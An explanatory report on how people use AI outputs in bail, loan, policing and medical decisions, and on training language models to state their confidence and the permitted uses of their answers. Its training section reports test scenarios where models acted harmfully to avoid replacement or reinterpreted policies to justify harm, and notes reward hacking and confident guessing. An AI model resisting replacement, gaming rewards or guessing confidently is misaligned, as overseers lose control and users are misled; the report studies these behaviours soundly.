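The scores show that the task was hard. A prediction earned 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome, so an answer of 50% always earned 0.75. Participants averaged 0.768 on the defendants, and the algorithm averaged 0.803. About 32% of the defendants in the profiles missed court or were arrested again, so answering 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have scored about 0.78, better than the average participant and only slightly worse than the algorithm. With predictions this weak, one outcome is little evidence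 of whether an estimate was good. If a defendant with a true risk of 20% is arrested again, a sound estimate looks like a mistake, which may be why learning the outcomes did not help.

Asking people to decide first also leaves a record of what they thought before the software could influence them. Suppose a judge first puts a defendant's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 50%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the score, which Green and Chen would record as an influence of 0.75. A court that kept such figures could see which judges always adopt the score and which ignore it. The method takes more time, though, and a busy official might enter a careless first answer just to see the software's. The experiment did not include a warning about what the score may count as, so it did not test the most common kind of status rule.

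Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public decided whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. The experiment tested whether a risk score changes only how risky someone seems, or also how much risk people will accept. It compared the decisions of participants who saw a score with those of participants who didn't, in cases that both groups considered equally risky.

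The score changed both. People who saw one became less willing to approve loans at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the bail cases, people who saw a score reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. An official who has seen a risk score might refuse a loan that another official would approve, even if both think the applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting. Reminding the first official that the score is only advisory may not help, because she never felt bound by it, and it still drew her attention to default and away from the purpose of the loan programme.

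The participants were not officials and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. Green and Chen argue that the results may still apply to professionals, since judges share many of the public's biases. They cite a simulated sentencing exercise with 340 judges, in which a risk assessment made judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The exercise could not show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

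The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that judges in real bail hearings in Kentucky changed their decisions when a risk-assessment system began to recommend what to do, although its predictions of risk stayed the same. This suggests that an institution could let an output inform a decision without steering it by showing the estimate and leaving out the recommendation. Kentucky, however, used recommendations to encourage release, and would lose that influence by leaving them out.

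Letting people adjust an algorithm's answer can make them more willing to use it but also make the results worse. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found both effects in an online experiment. An agency that judged human oversight by how readily staff accepted a new system would count such an arrangement as a success despite the worse results.

A recent trial in Utah could show more directly whether real judges improve on an algorithm. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that researchers randomly selected the arrested people for whom judges would receive recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool also tested in the Dane County trial. They developed a method for comparing judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone. If the tool alone would have made better decisions than judges who used it, then letting judges reject its advice makes decisions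 less accurate. The researchers must estimate how the tool alone would have done, because judges made every decision in the trial.

### Drug field tests: a good check that comes too late

Police had another quick test with limited standing, the colour test for drugs, long before they used face recognition. An officer who finds a suspicious powder can add it to chemicals that change colour if it contains a particular drug. Some legal substances produce the same colour, so the result is only presumptive until a laboratory confirms it.

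In principle, this is a better safeguard than most of the rules for face matches. The laboratory examines the substance itself with a more precise method and can easily contradict the field test. A photo lineup, by contrast, depends on the same resemblance as the face search.

Yet prosecutors have often accepted guilty pleas before the laboratory tested anything. A defendant who cannot afford bail may have to choose between waiting in jail for the result and pleading guilty in return for a short sentence. Even an innocent person may take the plea, especially one with a job or children to get back to. The Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which studies errors in criminal justice, estimated in 2024 that American police use these tests in about 773,000 arrests a year, and that about 30,000 of the people arrested, or 4%, have no illegal drugs.

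Suppose police make 1,000 arrests after positive field tests, and 40 of the people arrested have no drugs. The laboratory never makes a mistake but takes six weeks. If half of those 40 plead guilty within two weeks, 20 innocent people are convicted before the laboratory can clear them. A laboratory that reported within a few days could have prevented those convictions. After the plea, the conviction rests on the defendant's own admission, so the weakness of the field test no longer seems to matter, and the laboratory may have no reason to test the substance.

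The comparison shows that a limit fails when the consequence comes before the check, even if the check is good. Robert Williams had already spent a night in custody when Detroit police showed him the images that did not look like him. Patients in Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval can also go without treatment while they wait for an answer.

Delaying the consequence can hurt the people the delay is meant to help. If a court refused all guilty pleas until the laboratory had reported, the 20 innocent people in the example would avoid a conviction, but those in jail would stay there for another month. The rule would work much better if the court also released them, or if police sent the powder to the laboratory before arresting anyone. Police can usually check a face match before making an arrest. Unless the suspect is likely to flee or hurt someone, a detective can first find out where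 that person was on the day of the crime.

### Mandatory human checks in the EU and Canada

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act bars organisations from acting on an identification made by a remote biometric system, such as software that recognises faces at a distance, unless at least two people with suitable training and authority have separately verified it. This is stricter than a rule against relying solely on the software, because an organisation must still verify the identification even if it has other evidence.

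How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20%, the same as one reviewer alone, if they are always misled by the same resemblances. Two people who only compare photographs are likely to be closer to 20%. One of them could check the suspect's height or whereabouts instead, but Article 14(5) does not specify what verification involves. It also allows EU or national law to lift the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, so the requirement may not apply where a mistake would do the most harm.

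Article 26(10) has no such exception for its main limit on police. The article covers searches of recorded material, such as security footage, and forbids police from relying solely on the result to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. As with other sole-basis rules, a poor lineup might be enough to satisfy this limit. But police must also document each use in the case file and give regulators access on request, which would supply some of the records that auditors in Britain found missing.

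Neither limit applies yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It also identifies a problem with enforcing the act's broader requirement that people be able to override a system. A regulator can confirm that an organisation appointed and trained a reviewer, but not that the reviewer would notice a wrong answer. Unannounced test cases, like those an insurer could use, would help show whether the reviewer would notice.

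Canada's directive on automated decision-making binds federal agencies. The version that Green examined let software make decisions with little impact but required a human to make the final decision at the higher impact levels. This keeps reviewers from spending time on trivial cases. However, the directive does not require the human to gather further evidence, so an official who always follows the software would still comply.

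### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts already test the reliability of expert testimony. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods that have been reliably applied. A party might avoid this test by presenting an AI output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system without knowing how it works.

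The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule as proposed, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

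Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some worried that the rule would make it easier to present AI evidence without an expert, by setting out how to do it. Others thought the committee should wait, because lawyers were not yet presenting AI evidence without experts. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that lawyers already were, especially in criminal cases.

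The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. The party offering the evidence would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give reasonable notice so that the other side had a fair chance to respond.

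A note attached to the draft suggests that judges examine, among other things, whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Good results on passport photographs would therefore not be enough to support a face match from blurred footage. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the note suggests that the judge should usually exclude that answer unless testing shows a low error rate. That exception is sensible because a measured error rate is more useful to a judge than a formula, as with the COMPAS scores. The note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

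The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May 2026 that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing the kind of evidence the rule addresses. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may not need an expert, and an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under the current rules a judge could admit that kind of inference through a witness with no expertise, without testing its reliability. The defenders have the better case for some rule, since it would do little harm if such evidence turned out to be rare. The department also worries about which technologies the definition would cover,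 which is a stronger objection.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 and agreed unanimously to discuss the revised draft with AI experts and trial lawyers at a conference during its fall meeting. The changes are large enough that the draft would need another round of public comment, so it remains a proposal. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, noted that a related rule on deepfakes could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had published it that summer. On the same timetable, a Rule 707 published in the summer of 2027 would take effect in December 2029.

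### Why a test for trial evidence misses leads

Rule 707 would do little about the wrongful arrests that followed face matches. The revised draft applies to evidence "Presented at Trial", and a lead usually isn't presented there. Suppose a search suggests a man's name, a witness picks him from a lineup, and the prosecutor calls the witness at trial but never offers the match as evidence. The judge then has nothing to test under Rule 707. The rule would not entitle the defence to notice of the match either, because the notice duty covers only evidence that a party intends to offer.

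Most decisions about a suspect also happen outside a trial. Another federal rule, Rule 1101, exempts bail hearings, sentencing, and applications for arrest and search warrants from nearly all the rules of evidence. Rule 707 would therefore not cover a face match in a warrant application or a risk score at sentencing. Most defendants plead guilty, and Rule 707 would not help them either.

A strict test at trial might even encourage police to hide their use of the software, because prosecutors who expect a judge to exclude a match have more reason to build a case that doesn't mention it. They might find good independent evidence, which would help innocent suspects, or rely on a witness who picked a lookalike. When a match is used as a lead, a rule requiring police to disclose it to the judge who issues the warrant would be more useful, especially if courts excluded evidence police obtained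 by omitting it, as the trial judge did in the Cleveland murder case.

### Shifting blame or creating a duty

Green objects that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. The agency chooses the software and decides how many cases each official must handle, but when something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision gets the blame. At naviHealth, for example, staff allegedly risked discipline if rehabilitation stays differed too much from the forecast. If so, blaming a nurse for trusting the forecast too much would miss the main cause, which is the threat of discipline.

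Defenders of these rules can reply that the rules give an injured person a duty to enforce. If nobody has to check a match, a man who is wrongly arrested has trouble showing that anyone did wrong. In Osorio v. Kilmer, the federal judge let the claim go ahead because an officer needs more than an unsupported match to make an arrest. The case also supports Green, since Osorio is suing the detective and not the company that made the software.

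Courts can also hold the institution responsible if the rule binds it. The EU's Court of Justice did this in the SCHUFA case by treating the credit agency's score as a decision when lenders draw strongly on it. The UnitedHealth patients are likewise suing the insurer, not the staff who used its forecasts. Whether a limit shifts blame onto front-line workers therefore depends largely on whom it binds.

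A duty also has to be specific enough for a court to recognise a breach. A judge can find out whether two people separately verified a match before an arrest, or whether a laboratory tested a powder before a plea, but would find it much harder to establish whether an official's involvement was "meaningful". However, an organisation can satisfy a specific duty mechanically, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did by signing about one denial a second.

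Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The FDA already asks for similar evidence from makers of software that describes suspicious lesions.

The drawback is that an agency would have to keep relying on unaided human judgment while gathering evidence, even if the algorithm would have prevented mistakes. Laboratory experiments could shorten the wait, but people may behave differently when the decisions are real. A limited trial like Utah's would give better evidence. The agency could use the algorithm in randomly chosen cases, with the safeguards it planned to adopt, and expand its use only if those decisions turned out better than the others.

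## Do language models state the limits of their answers, and do readers heed them?

Police departments, courts and regulators usually set the limits on how an AI output may be used. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write in sentences, so their answers can also state their own limits. This matters most where no institution has set a rule, such as when someone at home asks a chatbot about their medicine.

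### Three kinds of statement

A model can qualify an answer with a general disclaimer, which warns that the model can be wrong or isn't a professional. It can also express confidence, in words or as a number, that this particular answer is right. Or it can add a status statement, which tells readers what they may use the answer for and what they must check first.

The table gives invented examples for two questions. In one, a person taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. In the other, a detective asks whether a man in security footage is the man in a driving licence photograph.

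| Statement | Ibuprofen with warfarin | Face comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I am an AI, not a doctor, and I can make mistakes." | "AI face comparisons can be wrong." |
| Expression of confidence | "I am about 95% sure that this combination raises your risk of bleeding." | "The two photographs probably show the same man." |
| Status statement | "This is reason enough to leave out the ibuprofen for now, but not to change your warfarin. Ask a pharmacist which painkiller you can take." | "This is a lead only and does not identify him. Before a lineup or an arrest, check where he was that day and whether his height fits." |

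A general disclaimer is usually the same for every answer. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* quotes the notice under ChatGPT's input box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The reader still has to work out which information is important and how to check it.

A model can express more confidence in one answer than in another, but that doesn't settle what the reader should do. Being 90% sure that two drugs are dangerous together is a good reason not to combine them, but the same confidence that they are safe is a poor reason to take both if the other 10% includes a serious bleed.

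Advice to see a doctor falls between a disclaimer and a status statement. It identifies who could check the answer, but not what the doctor should check or what the reader can safely do in the meantime.

### What models add to medical answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that general disclaimers had almost disappeared from language models' medical answers by 2025. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, they put 500 common patient questions three times to each of 17 models released between 2022 and 2025 and searched the answers for phrases such as "I am an AI". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

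The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model added disclaimers to 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

The study also reports that the share of medical-image answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with its results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to its answers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Even if the other three 2025 models added none, the average across the four would be about 10%.

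Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, because it does not describe the model's own limits. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit of newer models, counted both. It used 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions, as if a clinician, a family member or the patient were asking. Another model classified the 35,055 answers from 41 models. Only 11% contained a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified, but 85% recommended seeing a professional. The second figure may be somewhat high, since in a sample of 200 answers, people found such advice in 74% and the classifying model found it in 85%.

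The wording of the questions evidently has a large effect on how often models add disclaimers, so the change from 0.97% to 11% should not be read as a revival. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both studies, and in the newer one it added a disclaimer to only 12% of answers to patients and 24% of answers to family members, far below the earlier 80.7% for mental health.

Models also differ greatly. In the newer audit, 21 of the 41 models added disclaimers to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave patients almost no disclaimers but recommended a professional in nearly every answer to them. Sharma and colleagues' method would have recorded those answers as having no safety message.

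Models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and family members and 66% of answers to clinicians. The difference makes sense, because clinicians are professionals themselves. But a model may have to infer who is asking from the wording alone, so a patient who pastes in a line from their medical notes might get an answer meant for a clinician, which is less likely to include that advice.

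Neither study counted status statements. The closest evidence is from Flathers and colleagues, who found that models usually attached conditions when they recommended treatments they rated as poor first choices. For instance, an answer might suggest deep brain stimulation only if other treatments had failed. Unlike a disclaimer, such a condition specifies what has to happen first.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

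The simplest way for a model to express low confidence is to decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess instead. It calculates the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

In fall 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. At the high end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the maximum effort setting.

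These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so they don't show how often its answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which in effect subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and 11% rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon got fewer right, but only about 1 in 14 of its definite answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 4 for Fable 5.1. Carbon would therefore be safer for a reader who doesn't check answers, though someone who checks them all would get more correct ones from Fable. The questions are hard, so both models should do better on everyday ones.

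Training can change this behaviour quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the figure on an earlier version of the test had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised set of questions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse again.

When models do answer, their tone can mislead readers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they used words expressing certainty. The models in that research are now several years old.

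### What readers do with warnings

Experiments on general disclaimers have found little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent version of ChatGPT's standing warning. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

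Even without a warning, the students gave the AI's advice only about half the weight people typically give advice in such experiments, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from less than half the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than two and a half times the odds. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so a change of diagnosis was not a mistake, and the trial measured influence rather than accuracy.

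A much larger experiment tested more specific warnings. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw one of three banners above the chat, or none. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to their relationships and well-being.

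The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure, but neither reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People can evidently trust an adviser less and still adopt its opinion. The two explicit banners described a fault but didn't tell readers what to do about it, such as asking a friend who knows the other person.

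A disclaimer may even make some readers trust an answer more. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, and one respondent had more confidence in an AI answer because the disclaimer made the system seem aware of its limits. The survey found no significant effect of where a disclaimer appeared, but its measure was poor, since people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as those who saw one.

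*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, cites computer security research in which people paid less attention to warnings, and complied with them less, as the warnings were repeated. It recommends saving warnings for serious concerns and avoiding redundant ones, so a notice beneath every answer goes against its advice. It adds that only longer trials can show whether following this advice keeps people's attention.

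### What readers do with expressions of uncertainty

Stating uncertainty about a particular answer seems to work better than a general disclaimer, but the wording matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal phrase such as "there is uncertainty, but" was less effective. The change was modest, with participants agreeing with the AI 81% of the time when it never expressed doubt and 75% when it used the first-person phrase in half of its answers.

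More detail about uncertainty did not help in their own experiment. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from an older OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least certain about.

The shading made people agree with the model more often. The scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. The displays used typical uncertainty estimates, which often overstate confidence when the answer is wrong, so better calibrated estimates might have helped. Even so, a display meant to encourage caution can lead people to skip the outside check that would have caught the error.

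None of these experiments tested a full status statement, so whether readers would follow one is still an open question.

### How a limit gets lost between systems

Readers can heed a limit only if it reaches them. In the Cleveland murder case, for example, a judge could not heed Clearview AI's warning about its matches because the judge did not know police had used a match. When one AI system passes text to another, a limit can disappear without anyone deciding to leave it out.

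Language models can drop a study's limits when they summarise it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared models' summaries with the original texts and found that narrow claims had turned into general conclusions. For example, a finding that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men under 50 might become the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure. When the prompt asked for accuracy, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about 1.9 times as high as with a simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that users can't fix the problem just by asking the model to be accurate.

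The risk grows when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) work from each other's reports. Suppose one agent compares faces and reports that a man resembles the person in the footage, that this is only a lead, and that nobody has checked his height. A second agent summarizes the case file and keeps only the resemblance. A third drafts a warrant application stating that the man appears in the footage. If each hand-off had a 90% chance of preserving the stated limits, they would remain after five hand-offs only 59% of the time.

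Software can also remove a stated limit before a model reads it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, describe a fault in how their company's system packed documents for a model. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the system cut off the passage that contained the answer. After a repair, the passage reached the model in all 221. A similar fault could cut off a warning at the end of a long report.

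Their proposed remedy is to attach a structured record to each answer, with separate fields for its claims, its evidence and what remains unknown. If the system could not measure something, the record must give the reason instead of a zero or a default score, and software must keep this entry when it stores the record or passes it on. In the face comparison, "height: not checked" would stay in its own field however much an agent shortened the text. The proposal also includes "authority fidelity", which means that a system should not present its output as a decision when it should only support one. They have not yet tested that part.

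A field that nobody reads would have little more effect than a notice in a detective's file. The receiving software would have to act on it, for instance by blocking a lead-only match from being listed as evidence in a warrant application until an officer had entered independent evidence.

### Would more statements help?

One objection to adding more of these statements is that they make the useful ones harder to notice. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20 of which contain a serious error. If every answer carries a warning, a reader has to check 50 answers on average to find one error. If the model flags only 60 answers, including 15 of the 20 with errors, the reader has to check four on average. But the other five errors carry no flag, and readers may trust those answers more because the warning is missing. Selective warnings are therefore better only if the model is good at choosing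 which answers to flag.

Stating limits can also make an answer less useful. A clinician who asks about a drug gains nothing from advice to consult a clinician, and someone who can't afford a doctor may gain little from advice to see one if the answer doesn't also explain what is urgent.

The most serious objection is that a disclaimer can protect the developer while the answer still harms the reader. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) examined how models respond to risky diet requests, including ones from people who disclose an eating disorder. Some answers opened with a warning or a referral to a specialist and then gave specific diet advice, which was often unsafe. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of how models respond to people who plan to medicate themselves, sensibly marks an answer as unsafe if it helps someone carry out such a plan, even if it includes a warning. A status statement would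 not make such an answer safe either, because the reader can act on the advice without checking it.

The objections have less force against a specific statement of limits attached to a sound answer. A reader who learns only that the model can make mistakes has to choose between trusting it and ignoring it. In the trial with medical students, the warning could have named a test or symptom that would distinguish the two diagnoses. The students would then have had something to check, and researchers could have measured whether they checked it. But the right checks depend on what the reader intends to do. The same face comparison needs one check before a detective opens an inquiry and much stronger ones before an arrest. If the intended use is unclear, the model would have to ask or cover both.

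## Training models to state what their outputs may be used for

Under NYPD rules, a facial match counts only as a lead, however confident the software is. A language model working for an NYPD detective must therefore describe a match as a lead even if it is 99% sure that two photographs show the same man. Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately, which would help the detective decide which lead to follow first. But the model cannot infer the rule from the photographs, so to state what the match may count as, it also needs the rule and enough information about the case to apply it.

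### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and the model gets 0 for admitting that it doesn't know, just as it does for a mistake, so it learns to guess.

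Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the score. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer and earns:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it scores 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it states 1.0, it scores 1 or −1, for an average of 0.40.

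If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward for an answer by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A small change to the formula can undo this. If developers doubled the penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 on average. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. On the hardest questions in one test, a small model was right 9.6% of the time when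 trained with the doubled penalty, compared with 20.3% when trained with the RLCR reward.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. RLCR reduced this gap to 3 points with nearly the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34 points. On six unfamiliar tests, however, the gap was 21 points after RLCR, compared with 46 after ordinary training.

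Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer a partial explanation. Before calibration training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model produces, so a model that rarely states low confidence has few chances to learn when to state it. Even after RLCR, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

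To fix this, they first show the model examples from the whole range of confidence. If the model solved a question in 30 of 50 attempts, a correct attempt gets a confidence target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3, each halfway between the 60% success rate and the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried and left accuracy about the same. Other papers extend the training to confidence stated before the final answer. *CALIBER* (2026) covers confidence stated before and after reasoning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence stated during it.

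Even perfect calibration would not enable a model to state what its answer may count as, because the reward is based on comparing the answer with an answer key, regardless of who will use the answer or for what.

### Learning a written rule

AI developers already train models to follow written policies about dangerous requests. Models used to learn such policies indirectly, from large numbers of approved and rejected answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of the policies.

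The developers start with a model trained to be helpful. They put the relevant policy in its instructions and give it requests. Before answering each one, the model reasons through it and cites the clauses that apply. A second model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the instructions and train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with the second model again scoring the answers against the policy.

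A developer could use status rules in place of the safety policies. The reasoning in each example would establish who is asking, what they plan to do, which clause covers it and whether the file contains the evidence the clause requires.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, became better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The second improvement is relevant here because a model also has to learn when a status statement is unnecessary.

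The training does not make a model follow a rule every time. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning from seven models to train six others, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The trained models learned the reasoning pattern but kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. A model trained to say that its output may be used only as a lead might likewise state that limit in one answer and omit it in another answer about the same case, though larger models may be more consistent.

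Models seem to follow a rule better when their training explains the reasons for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a written specification of how they should behave, then on examples of that behaviour. They tested the models as email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by harmful means. One model's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5%, and another's from 54% to 7%. With a version of deliberative alignment without reinforcement learning, the rates were 48% and 14%. The advantage may shrink with more training, since the simpler method caught up on the second model when it had many more examples.

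The same researchers found that a model trained on rules alone reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when they added more detailed rules and to 2% when they added explanations instead. Police have misread their own rules in a similar way, by treating a photo lineup as independent support for a face match. A model that had learned why a lineup is weak evidence might recognise the same problem in a voice comparison or a sketch, which the written rule may not mention.

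Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with Anthropic's models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct in similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, reduced it to about 1%, even though the conversations were nothing like the test scenarios. The researchers warn that training on scenarios close to the test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

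These experiments measured harmful behaviour, not whether models correctly state what an answer may be used for. Rules about permitted uses may be easier to learn, because a model usually has no competing goal that would lead it to omit them. But these rules vary from place to place, so a model that has thoroughly learned one may apply it where a different one is in force.

### Rules supplied by the institution

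A police department or lender can put its current rule in the instructions it gives the model. This is better than relying on training for local details, because training is slow and rules change. Training on documents from before July 2026, for instance, would not cover the EU's postponement of its limit on police face searches.

In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote 103 rules for five uses, including health education and travel planning, and tested how well 33 models followed them on 1,500 requests. An answer that broke any safety rule scored 0. Other answers scored 0.3 plus up to 0.7 for following the remaining rules. Most models averaged below 65%, while the best, GPT-5-chat, reached 82%. Making one smaller model check its draft against the rules before answering raised its score from 51% to 63%.

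These models are now old, and two-thirds of the requests were unsafe ones that the researchers had disguised. A detective asking for a case summary would rarely be trying to trick the model. Still, the results suggest that an institution should test whether a model follows its rule before relying on it.

Developers can train models to apply supplied rules by grading answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation:

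reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) ÷ total weight

A rubric for face matches might give 5 points for stating that the match is a lead, 3 for naming a check missing from the file and 2 for avoiding irrelevant warnings. An answer that does the first two but adds an irrelevant warning scores 0.8 out of 1. An answer with no warning scores 0.2 and one with only an irrelevant disclaimer scores 0, so the model gains nothing by adding one to be safe.

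### A procedure for stating standing

These methods could be combined into the following procedure, which is a synthesis and not an existing system. Before giving an answer, the model would:

1. identify the intended use and the rule that governs it, and ask if either is unclear and matters;
2. state what the answer may count as under that rule, however confident it is;
3. name the most important check that the file does not yet contain;
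4. attach the limit and any unfinished checks as data that later systems must carry;
5. leave out the statement if no limit applies.

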